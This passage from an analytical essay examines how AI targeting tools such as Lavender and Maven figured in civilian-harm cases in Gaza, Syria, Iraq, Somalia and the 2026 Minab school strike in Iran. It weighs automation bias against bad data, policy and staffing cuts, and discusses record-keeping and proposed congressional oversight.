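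The footnote is a reasonable correction to the idea that one officer's 20 seconds were the whole of Israel's review. But the two claims are more compatible than it implies, because a vetting step can be very short. If commanders had decided that 90% accuracy was good enough, an officer had little left to do except look for obvious mistakes, and 20 seconds may have been all the rules required.

The same dispute returned in September 2026 with the documentary *NAZA* (Abraham and Szor, 2026), named after the Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage. Its directors interviewed 24 unnamed soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. According to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026), the film includes testimony that AI-based systems picked out suspected low-ranking Hamas members, whom the military then attacked at home.

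A military official replied that targeting has seven stages and that the film's witnesses had worked only in the first, according to i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026). Zlochin (2026) makes the same objection in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*. He writes that intelligence officers assess targets but operational commanders decide on strikes, and that around 100 military lawyers were deployed within hours of the October attack to review the strikes. The Guardian, which produced the film, answered that its witnesses included people involved in operations and final authorisation. One officer in the film says he cleared strikes on hundreds of homes after listening to the families inside.

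The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day. Split among 100 lawyers, that is four or five each, which allows more than two hours per target in a ten-hour shift. Some targets quite possibly got a careful legal review after a hasty look by an intelligence officer. Whether that review could catch a wrong name depends on what the lawyers saw. If they received "Hamas operative" as an established fact and assessed only the bomb and the expected civilian deaths, they could do their job well and still approve a strike on the wrong man. Captain Rogers had the same problem on the *Vincennes*, where everyone after the first operator worked from the F-14 label.

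### Overtrust, orders or pressure

A 20-second review of a Lavender target could have at least three causes, each of which would leave different evidence, though critics often cite the system as a case of automation bias.

| Cause of weak review | Records that would point to it | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias: officers trusted the software too much | Officers had the time and the orders to check, but approved targets that the evidence in front of them contradicted | Better training, or judging the evidence before seeing the score |
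| Policy: commanders set permissive rules | Orders set a low threshold or required no check, and review times fell when the orders changed | Stricter orders |
| Incentives: commanders judged staff by output | Officers refused fewer targets when the target bank was running low, or suffered for refusing | Measuring errors as well as output |

The best evidence for automation bias is the officers' statement that they treated Lavender's output "as if it were a human decision". But they also said they knew its error rate and had permission to accept it. Someone who follows a program he believes is wrong one time in ten, because his commander has approved that error rate, is not necessarily overestimating the program. The experiment by Shereshevsky and colleagues, in which Israeli military personnel trusted human sources more than AI, also counts somewhat against automation bias as an explanation.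 The bias may have done more damage among commanders, if they read more into the 90% figure than one sample could support.

There is more evidence for policy. The officers said they had sweeping approval to use the lists. Others who had chosen targets in earlier wars told the Guardian that staff used to discuss each person before a legal adviser signed off on the decision, according to a press report archived by the AI Incident Database. That change looks like a decision about procedure, though trust in the software may have prompted it. The researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, interviewed in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), attribute the harm to Lavender's design and argue that the system violates international humanitarian law. If they are right, a more attentive officer at the end of the process could prevent only part of the harm.

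Rules about civilian deaths are a separate matter of policy, and the soldiers and the military directly contradict each other on them. The soldiers in *NAZA* describe a number of civilian deaths that the military would accept for each strike, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage*. The military told Ben Kimon that it never automatically authorised strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk, such as 20 for a junior operative. Zlochin correctly points out that other Western militaries estimate civilian deaths too, but an estimate is different from an allowance. Proportionality requires a commander to weigh each strike, and with a standing allowance much of that weighing would be done in advance.

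Pressure to produce targets is also well documented. "They were always pressuring us, to provide more targets," one intelligence officer said, according to Ynet. Ben Daniel, citing the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth, writes that two days into the war the chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, and Netanyahu said he did not care about targets. The Gospel later refilled the target bank quickly enough for the bombing to continue without a pause, according to two people quoted in a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald. Even before the war, the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit had described people in a book as a "bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets, a view that gives reviewers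 working under such a commander good reason to be quick.

On this evidence, policy and incentives explain more of the weak review than automation bias does. Policy and incentives probably worked together, since a leader who wants more targets can lower the threshold, drop a check, or keep asking for more. But nearly all the evidence is testimony from people whose names and roles outsiders cannot verify. Officers who took part in the killing have a reason to blame their orders, and the military has a reason to deny that those orders existed.

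The military could test all three explanations with records it may already have of when each officer opened and approved a target, which targets officers refused, and what threshold and orders applied that day. It says it has reviewed hundreds of incidents after assessing the results of its strikes. It could publish how many of those incidents began with Lavender or the Gospel, and at which of the seven stages someone might have caught the mistake.

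### How far this applies to US forces

The figures from Gaza do not apply to the Maven Smart System. Maven's image-recognition models detect objects such as vehicles, whereas Lavender reportedly scores people. US forces also have their own rules of engagement and different aims. Deterrence by denial depends largely on finding ships and missile launchers, and a warship at sea is much easier to tell from a civilian object than a junior militant is from a civilian.

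The same threshold arithmetic applies to Maven, because its models also produce scores and someone has to decide how high a score must be before a box appears on the screen. American commanders may also be tempted to lower that threshold. Because outside vetting is optional, a commander who ran short of targets could accept less certain identifications without skipping any required step. Directive 3000.09 does not settle who may lower the threshold during a war.

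## Maven-assisted strikes in Iraq, Syria and Somalia

US forces have had Maven's image recognition in the field since December 2017, but it is hard to find out how it has affected civilians. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. After it accepted that one strike had killed a civilian, a spokesperson said there was no way of knowing whether AI had been used. Most of the public evidence comes from Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, a lawsuit, and outside counts of deaths.

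### The van at Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the hideout of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Barakat Ahmad Barakat, a farm labourer, was on his way home from an olive press in a van with two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing on Manson's book, reports that Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. Helicopter fire killed both of Barakat's friends. Barakat lost his right hand and later part of the arm.

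Maven correctly identified a vehicle on the road, but people had to judge whether the men inside were enemies. NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) describes how they did so, using a redacted 2020 Pentagon review that NPR obtained by suing. At 11:26 p.m. troops saw the van approach a junction where US forces had just fought. They watched it drive 165 metres towards the compound and the soldiers on the road ahead. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots 15 to 20 metres in front of the van, then hit it. NPR calculated that even at 15 miles per hour, the driver had only two or three seconds to react. The van would have taken about 25 seconds to drive the 165 metres at that speed, and US forces did nothing in that time to turn it back.

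The reviewers still took the driver's failure to stop as a sign of hostile intent, much as the *Vincennes* crew had interpreted an airliner's silence. The commander had reason to hurry, since a van approaching soldiers at night could carry a bomb. The reviewers had months, but they apparently never contacted Barakat. One analyst recommended a top-secret annex of any intelligence that the men were fighters, but US Central Command (CENTCOM) later found no record that anyone had written it. The reviewers also cited the lack of metadata (the time and place recorded in an image file) in photographs from NPR and the monitoring group Airwars. Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm* points out that most social media services remove this data automatically.

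The Pentagon rejected Barakat's claim. In 2024 CENTCOM told NPR that a second review was nearly finished and would make a "final determination" about whether the men were civilians. The military never released the results, according to Shabibi.

Maven prevented an omission error at Barisha, in the sense that it found a vehicle people had overlooked. It may also have encouraged a commission error, depending on what the commander saw. A box marked "enemy vehicle" could have influenced people's judgment, whereas one marked "vehicle" would have left the judgment to them. NPR's account of the review begins with troops seeing the van and doesn't explain how they first noticed it.

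### The student in al-Qaim

On 2 February 2024, US aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a drone attack that had killed three US service members in Jordan. In al-Qaim, in western Iraq, a missile hit a parked car, and the blast killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who had just stepped outside after hearing a noise and was a few metres from the car.

Later that month, CENTCOM's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that Maven's algorithms had helped narrow down the targets for those strikes, according to Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*. She said the software helped to find possible targets but did not verify them, and that a person checked every step involving AI. She also said that "it tends to be pretty obvious when something is off". *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, reports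 that Maven labelled clouds as flying school buses during early tests in Somalia. An error like that is obvious, but a wrong label on a real car is much harder to notice.

The military acknowledged the death in stages. In December 2024 the US-led coalition reported that two civilian deaths "more likely than not" resulted from a US strike. According to Airwars, the entry covered both al-Qaim and a place in Syria and did not specify where the two people died. In January 2025 the Air Force's chief of staff signed a letter of condolence to al-Rawi's family that did not describe the strike. In July, according to The Dallas Express, the Pentagon acknowledged that an air strike in Iraq had killed one man in early February 2024.

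Airwars and The Independent then asked whether AI had caused the error. They published the answers in March 2026 in Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) and The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026).

| Question | What US officials have said |
|---|---|
| Did a US strike kill al-Rawi? | Yes, in effect, through the letter and the July 2025 report |
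| Did Maven help to find targets that night? | Yes, for more than 85 strikes |
| Did Maven help to find the target beside him? | First "no indication that AI was used", then "no way of knowing" |
| Did staff make a mistake? | They found no errors in the analysts' vetting or the estimate of civilian harm |

Prospect later wrote that Airwars had confirmed the use of AI targeting in this strike, but Airwars had put a question mark in its headline. The evidence supports only the claim that Maven probably helped. CENTCOM's total for the night was also "more than 85", so if Moore was right, the software helped with nearly every target. But an unnamed official said that aircraft also hit a few targets that appeared as the mission began, and the car could have been one of them.

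The spokesperson's two answers can both be true if the files do not record which software staff used. An investigator reading such files would find "no indication" of AI even if staff had used it. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and says none has examined the technology used to select the target.

Jessica Dorsey told The Independent that the second answer implies the military keeps no record it could use to trace the intelligence behind a strike. But a record may exist that the spokesperson could not see. Shabibi writes in *Maven's dawn* (2026), the version of the article published by Airwars, that the number of Maven-aided strikes in Iraq and Syria is classified, which suggests that somebody could produce a count. If so, the people answering questions about a civilian's death did not have that information.

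Proof that Maven had found the car would not show that Maven caused al-Rawi's death, because the car may have been a lawful target and al-Rawi was probably a bystander. One local source listed him among a militia's dead, but most called him a civilian. It would be more useful to ask whether anyone could have seen him in time, and software might help with that. *Point, click, destroy* recounts that an analyst once took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a planned drone strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. This illustrates how AI could protect civilians, but it is one test on one video. In Afghanistan the software labelled trees as people, and crews that get frequent false alarms will soon ignore them.

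### Somalia before and after Maven

Single cases can't show whether Maven made strikes more or less dangerous overall. Shabibi therefore compared Airwars' records for Somalia in the two years before and after December 2017, when Maven reached the Baledogle air base. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except the last row, which is deaths divided by strikes.

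| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect more strikes and 19 reflect more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly 9 of 64 to 31 of 153, but this is weak evidence because chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time.

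Data collection may also have mattered. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information for the years before 2019, so the collectors changed partway through the second period.

The Intercept (2020) reported that President Trump declared parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017. This removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill civilians. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors.

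The increase seems to have begun before Maven arrived, as it should have if the looser rules caused it. The War Horse, using Airwars data, reports 19 strikes in 2016. If the two counts are comparable, about 45 of the 64 earlier strikes were outside 2016, nearly all in the first eleven months of 2017. The average after Maven's arrival was about 77 a year. Amnesty International alleged that two strikes in October and November 2017 killed five civilians. The US military rejected Amnesty's conclusions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*.

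Maven could still have contributed, since its purpose was to find more targets faster. But troops did not begin to rely on the software as soon as it arrived in December 2017. Lawfare recounts that special operators first found it useless and disconnected it. They later found some uses for it, although more than half of its detections were still wrong.

The comparison does not show that Maven caused the additional deaths, but it weakens the claim that AI made strikes safer, because supporters can't point to any fall in harm after the software arrived. Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence of such a benefit, which is fair, but the looser rules could have hidden one. If each of the 153 strikes had a 20% risk of harm and Maven halved that risk in 30 of them, the number of harmful strikes would fall from about 31 to 28, and nobody would notice the difference without knowing which 30 strikes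 Maven had assisted. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The military could test that claim with its own data if it knows which strikes Maven assisted.

### What a usable record would hold

For the vehicle in the orchard, a record that an investigator could use might look like this:

| Entry | Example | What an investigator could check |
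|---|---|---|
| Proposal | "Launcher" 0.55, "drilling rig" 0.40, with the model's version number | Whether the software was wrong, and how close it came to being right |
| Sources | One drone image and an eight-year-old site record | Whether the evidence was independent and up to date |
| What the officer saw | The label and coordinates for 40 seconds, with the full image unopened | Whether the officer could have noticed the mistake |
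| Changes | Label kept, smaller weapon chosen | Where a person affected the result |
| Refusals | 12 of that day's 90 proposals, with reasons | How often officers overruled the software, and whether they were right to |

Records of refusals are easy to lose because no strike follows a refusal. Without them, an investigator would see 78 approved strikes and no sign that anyone had refused a proposal. The military would also have to keep the original video, since a list of proposals can't show what the software missed.

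Staff do most of this work inside the Maven Smart System, so the system could save most of these entries automatically and may already do so. Airwars reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Maven, has created a standard notice for intelligence products made with AI. If that notice stayed in the target's folder, a spokesperson could at least say whether AI had contributed to a strike.

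The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* cites a 2023 instruction to archive accurate data on operations "to the greatest extent practicable" and to document the causes of civilian harm. Those causes could include a mistaken label.

A strike near El Buur, Somalia, in April 2018 shows how much a good record can reveal. The military first announced that it had killed five "terrorists", but the dead included a woman and her four-year-old daughter. *Civilians Killed by U.S. Drone Strike in Somalia* (Rainforest Journalism Fund, 2023) describes an internal review which found that analysts had disagreed about who was in the vehicle and had felt pressure to strike quickly. In 2025 US Africa Command re-examined the footage with new methods, interviewed more people and concluded that the strike had also killed a teenage boy.

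Even a complete log can't show whether an officer who had an image open for 40 seconds thought about it. Officers who expect an investigation may write down reasons that will look good later. A log also can't show whether people would have found the target without the software. To estimate that, the military could have analysts search a sample of the same video without Maven's labels.

### Reasons for secrecy

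The military has good reasons to keep much of this secret. An enemy who learned which sensor had found a launcher could hide the next one from it. A strike record might also expose an informant or intelligence from an ally. The Department of War says its assessments use planning data and intelligence that outside organisations do not have. This may make the assessments more accurate, but outsiders can't check them.

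These are reasons to restrict who reads a record, not for failing to keep one. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, accepts that sensitive operational information needs protection, but wants documentation that supports independent review as well as internal record-keeping. Inspectors or members of Congress with security clearances could read the full files. The public could see yearly totals of strikes with and without AI assistance, and how many of each harmed civilians. Moore had already disclosed that Maven helped with more than 85 strikes on one night, so an enemy would learn very little from being told whether it was used in one of them.

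Limited storage is a practical objection to keeping data, but the military has overcome it when it wanted the data. According to *Point, click, destroy*, the hard drives on the Navy's P-8 submarine-hunting aircraft used to be wiped after every mission. Maven's developers needed the recordings to train a model and eventually got them, though the Navy resisted at first.

The public now has less official information about US strikes in Somalia. US Africa Command counted at least 104 strikes there in 2026 by the start of December, but it stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026). Airwars can still collect local reports of deaths, but it has fewer official figures to compare them with.

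## The Minab school strike of 28 February 2026

On the first morning of the US war with Iran, American cruise missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The building had once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard naval compound next door, and the US target database still listed it as part of the compound about ten years after a wall had separated the two. US forces were using the Maven Smart System to plan their strikes. People involved in an unpublished Pentagon review have blamed both the outdated record and excessive trust in Maven, while others say that AI had little to do with it.

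The missiles killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026), an account of a UN fact-finding mission's report. Airwars (2026) gives the same figures from its own list of names, which includes no child older than 13. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils and an unborn child. Earlier reports put the death toll at 168, and in March The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 dead.

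Accounts of the time of the first impact range from 10:45 to 11:20. Iran had just closed its schools because of the war, and many parents had half an hour or less to collect their children. According to Just Security, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents after the first missile hit, and the second missile hit that room. Most accounts describe two missiles, though some describe three.

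### A record that stayed wrong for ten years

US staff had probably chosen the compound long before the war. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that it was likely on a list of planned targets that the United States had built up over decades. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, maintains the list, and military lawyers review it. If anyone had identified the building as a school, staff would have removed it from the list.

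Bloomberg published the fullest account of the error in September 2026, citing Pentagon officials with direct knowledge of the internal review. Kalinin's *Провал разведки и технологий* (2026) ("A Failure of Intelligence and Technology") summarises it in Russian. Satellite pictures had shown new walls and separate entrances for almost ten years. A US analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the main target database.

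Someone had to copy the note across, and nobody did. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report, describes a target database called MIDB that dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. The Defense Intelligence Agency is supposed to replace it with an automated system called MARS but is years behind schedule. Congress's auditors criticised the system in 2020. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry.

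The agency had also concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea rather than on Iran's navy, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times story published in the Oman Observer. A file on a provincial naval compound was therefore unlikely to get much attention until a president decided to attack the navy.

The New York Times also reported that the imagery was seven years old, which only partly explains the mistake. If the wall went up about ten years ago, a picture from 2019 would already have shown it, and a reviewer could have noticed the change by comparing that picture with an older one. The 2019 analyst evidently did notice it. Still, a recent picture would have made the mistake much easier to catch. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) found people in front of the school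 in a satellite image from 1 December 2025, and walls that appeared to have been repainted since September 2024.

Deterrence by denial depends on having such lists ready, and they go out of date even when nobody makes a new mistake. If one listed site in 1,000 turns civilian each year and nobody checks, about 1% of the records are wrong after ten years, which means about ten wrong targets in a day of 1,000 strikes. If a command keeps 10,000 sites on file and an analyst needs two hours to compare each one with a recent picture and public sources, a yearly check takes 20,000 hours, the work of about 12 full-time analysts. These numbers are invented, but the work is probably manageable in peacetime and very hard to catch up on in the last week before a war.

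### The last days before the strike

Albergotti's sources say that reviewers would have checked the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack. A reviewer who noticed something odd would usually ask for a software comparison of satellite images to look for changes. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this for Minab. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that staff had added hundreds of locations to the lists of possible targets in the preceding weeks, so the reviewers probably also had a heavy workload.

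Some reports suggest that commanders had a reason to stop. Just Security refers to reporting that they bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike, and The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* covers the same allegation. How strong that reason was depends on what the warnings covered. A warning about this file would have given the commander a specific doubt to resolve, while a general notice that many records were old would have applied to hundreds of targets, and taking it seriously would have meant delaying much of the first day's attack.

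The missiles seem to have hit their intended target. The UN mission concluded that US forces had targeted the school building itself, rather than hitting it by accident while attacking the compound (Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026). That finding is compatible with the database error, since planners who believed the building was a naval facility would have aimed at it. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It called the school "clearly identifiable" and said the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence" (quoted in Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026). The State Department said the mission's report was not credible.

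### AI in the opening days of the war

US forces had hit more than 2,000 targets by 5 March, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, described the effort as nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. According to The Truth International's *US confirms AI tools used in Iran war*, he confirmed that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data but said people always made the final decision on targets. In testimony to a House committee in May, Stanley (2026) presented the war as proof that the Pentagon's AI strategy worked and cited a fourfold rise in users.

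Reports differ on what the first day's figure of 1,000 refers to. Bloomberg writes that US forces *hit* 1,000 targets, Just Security that they *selected* more than 1,000, and The Decoder that Maven, with the language model Claude inside it, *suggested* roughly 1,000. Journalists have probably applied one count of strikes to different stages of the process. If all three reports are correct, however, staff approved almost everything the software proposed. Without a separate count of proposals, nobody outside the military can work out how often reviewers rejected them.

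Accounts also differ on what Maven did with this target. Citing Central Command's preliminary assessment, Klare reports that the school was on an AI-generated target list. Albergotti's sources say that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the compound was fixed and already on file. Both could be true if Maven put an old entry into a new ranked list. The software would then have recommended the strike without identifying anything, and an officer could easily have mistaken the recommendation for a fresh judgment about the building.

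Claude seems to have played a smaller part than early speculation suggested. According to The Nightly's *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. A model that summarised the compound's file would probably have repeated the file's mistake.

### An investigation that stayed unpublished

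President Trump initially said that Iran had hit the school. Within two weeks, the New York Times reported a preliminary finding that Central Command had fired on coordinates from the old database entry, and Hegseth announced a formal investigation. A US official later told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been struck, according to a July story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In May, Cooper called the investigation complex and promised to publish its findings, but said only that the attack "correlated" with US strikes on the Guard's base.

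Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The same month, CNN reported a problem with the separate intelligence review that normally follows such an error. Crust News writes that nobody had ordered the review, while The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* describes it as delayed. In either case, the agencies best placed to find other entries with the same fault had not finished looking for them when strikes that depended on those entries went ahead.

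In October, Bloomberg reported that the main report had been almost complete for months and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold it at least until after the midterm elections on 3 November. As of early December, the Pentagon did not appear to have published it. The public evidence about AI's role therefore still consists almost entirely of conflicting accounts from anonymous officials.

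### Bad data, trust in the software or too few people

The officials who spoke to the New York Times in March thought AI was unlikely to be to blame. Albergotti's sources went further and said AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can take in more information than people can and a simple internet search would have found the school. Reuters reported that Iranian business listings included it. But Maven was already in use at Central Command, and its users did not catch the error. Albergotti's sources were describing what software could do if someone connected it to current images and the web and told it to look for schools.

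In the Lawfare article *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) also rejects AI as the main cause. She blames a "deeply flawed decision-making process" that would be dangerous with or without AI. But she expects software to make matters worse, because it spreads bad data faster and people tend to trust its output too much.

Bloomberg's sources had more time to find out what happened. According to Kalinin's summary, they said some Central Command staff had expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the source data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike. If both accounts are accurate, some staff were relying on the software for checks that its maker considered the users' job.

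This would be an omission error, a form of automation bias. Officers who expect a warning about old data will take the absence of one as a sign that the data is current, much as the operator in the earlier example waited for the program to raise an alarm about a bus when it could not. Reports of bypassed warnings complicate this explanation. If commanders overrode a warning about this file, they took a risk rather than being misled by a missing warning, and the remedy is tighter rules about who may accept such a risk.

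One way to compare the causes is to ask, for each one, whether the school would still have been hit if that cause alone had been different. The answers below are judgments based on the public reports.

| What might have been different | Would the school have escaped? |
|---|---|
| Someone copied the 2019 note into the target database | Almost certainly |
| Staff planned from the same database without Maven | Probably not, unless slower planning had dropped the compound from the first day's strikes |
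| Officers distrusted Maven and checked its proposal against the database | No, because the database contained the error |
| A reviewer looked at a recent picture or searched the web | Probably |
| Central Command kept all its civilian-harm staff | Perhaps, if one of them had reviewed this site |

The incorrect database record comes closest to being a necessary cause, so "bad data" is a better short explanation than "automation bias". But every large database contains mistakes, and the military has people review targets to catch them. Too much trust in Maven or too few reviewers could explain why nobody looked further. The public evidence doesn't show which mattered more.

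The second row of the table also suggests that speed could have affected the timing of the strike, apart from any effect on the quality of review. Without the tenfold rise that came with Maven, the first day's list would have been shorter, and planners might have left a minor naval compound for later in the week. Iran had already ordered its schools to close, so the same mistaken strike a day later would probably have hit an almost empty building. However, planners wanted to surprise the Iranian military and could have put the compound in the first wave even without Maven.

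### Fourteen minutes per target

Albergotti writes that Maven condenses hours or days of planning work into minutes. In *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a strongly partisan summary of the Bloomberg investigation, Erfan (2026) says that staff relied on the system for work that used to take analysts hours. Neither writer says how long anyone spent on the school.

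A rough calculation gives a sense of the load. Suppose that 1,000 proposals arrive in a day and that ten review teams work around the clock. The number of teams is an assumption, because the military has not published its staffing. The teams have

*10 × 24 × 60 = 14,400 minutes,*

or 14.4 minutes for each proposal. At 100 proposals a day, the same teams would have 144 minutes each. Keeping that standard after a tenfold rise would take 100 teams.

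The calculation is somewhat unfair to the military, because staff can review planned targets before the war begins. If the ten teams had used the full 48 hours before the strikes, they would have had almost 29 minutes per target, and more if they had started earlier. The building had been on file for years, so the shortage of time to check it resulted largely from how the command had arranged the work. The command could also have left out any target it had not checked.

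A slower review would have caught the error only if the reviewers had consulted a source outside the database. Staff had already reviewed the building several times, presumably with less hurry, without correcting the entry. A two-minute internet search would probably have been enough. But people in a hurry are less likely to check outside sources, especially for a site that nobody has questioned.

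The reviewers also needed to be told what to check. Someone asked to confirm that a naval compound is still there would see guard posts and walls in the recent picture and approve. That answer would be correct for most of the site. A reviewer who had to account for each building separately would have had to explain why people were standing outside this one.

### Fewer people to look for civilians

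Crootof writes that after the Pentagon adopted an action plan on civilian harm in 2022, it hired about 166 people across the department to reduce that harm. They were to study past mistakes and build the lessons into planning. Researchers who examined more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification had caused half of the civilian harm in Afghanistan. Special operations missions also succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell, which is evidence against a trade-off between reducing civilian harm and fighting well.

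The Pentagon cut these teams by about 90% under Hegseth, according to Kalinin's summary of the Bloomberg report. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and nobody on it checked the Minab site before the strike. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon report on the department's civilian-protection centre. The centre had cut most of its staff and scrapped a database of records while developing an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work.

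If Central Command's team had spent 20 ten-hour days before the war reviewing the first 1,000 targets, ten people could have spent two person-hours on each target, and one person could have spent 12 minutes. Two hours is enough to compare old and new pictures of a site and search for its name. But the team had other duties and might never have received the full list, so nobody can say whether ten people would have found the school.

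The shortage also began well before these cuts. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had become a dying career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that even in 2017 he could barely find people for the work. He still saw no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence. The staff cuts cannot explain why nobody corrected the database in 2019, but they probably made it less likely that someone would notice the error in 2026.

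### Vetting, date flags and map checks

A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it asked the intelligence agencies to vet them.

The Minab strike exposes a weakness in optional vetting. Staff rely partly on a target's file to decide whether the target is doubtful enough to vet. If the file lists a school as a naval building, it gives them no reason to request the vetting that would reveal the error.

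Mandatory vetting would remove that choice. It would be slow, but most fixed targets are on file long enough for the agencies to examine them in peacetime. The main risk is that an agency treats its own old entry as confirmation, so that two approvals rest on one source. A useful rule would require the agency to check a recent image of the site or a source outside the database.

The software could also flag entries based on how long ago someone last confirmed what the building was used for. Correcting a coordinate or repeating a review should not reset that date. If most entries are old, officers will soon learn to click past the flags, as commanders at Central Command may already have done with the reported warnings. Requiring a named officer to write down why an old entry is still reliable would make the flag harder to ignore.

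Some targeting experts hope for an automatic check of targets against public services such as Google Maps, according to The Decoder. This is the most promising of these ideas for a case like Minab, because it would look for contrary evidence at every site, even if no one was suspicious. It would also let reviewers focus on doubtful sites. In the earlier example of 1,000 targets, ten of which are wrongly listed civilian sites, suppose the check flags 50 sites, including eight of those ten. If the ten teams spend two minutes on every target, they use 2,000 of their 14,400 minutes, which leaves about four hours for each flagged site. The other two civilian sites get only two minutes each, so the check would reduce mistakes but not eliminate them.

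Public maps can be wrong, and an enemy could label a missile base as a school, so the result should go to a person rather than automatically remove a target. Military staff would also need a way to search without revealing which sites interest them, perhaps by keeping a copy of the maps on their own network.

### What Congress has proposed

The title of NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* suggests that the committee's leaders did not know how the military was using AI against Iran. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. The Minab strike supports their concern, since people approved it without recognising the school.

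The House committee's defence bill would order the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, narrowing the gap that now leaves most targeting software outside the directive. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark called the extension a "big change". Hudson, in an opinion article, calls the bill a start but also proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should suspend a system's use in comparable missions while independent reviewers examine the data and the approvals. After Minab, such a suspension could have prompted a search for similar errors. But if the fault lay mainly in the database, suspending Maven alone would have left staff planning from the same wrong entries with slower tools, so the suspension would have to cover unverified records too.

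A separate bipartisan House bill, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, comes closer to requiring an independent check. It would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). That would help if Maven had misread an image. At Minab, however, a commander might have met the requirement by consulting the target database, a non-AI source that listed the school as part of the naval compound.
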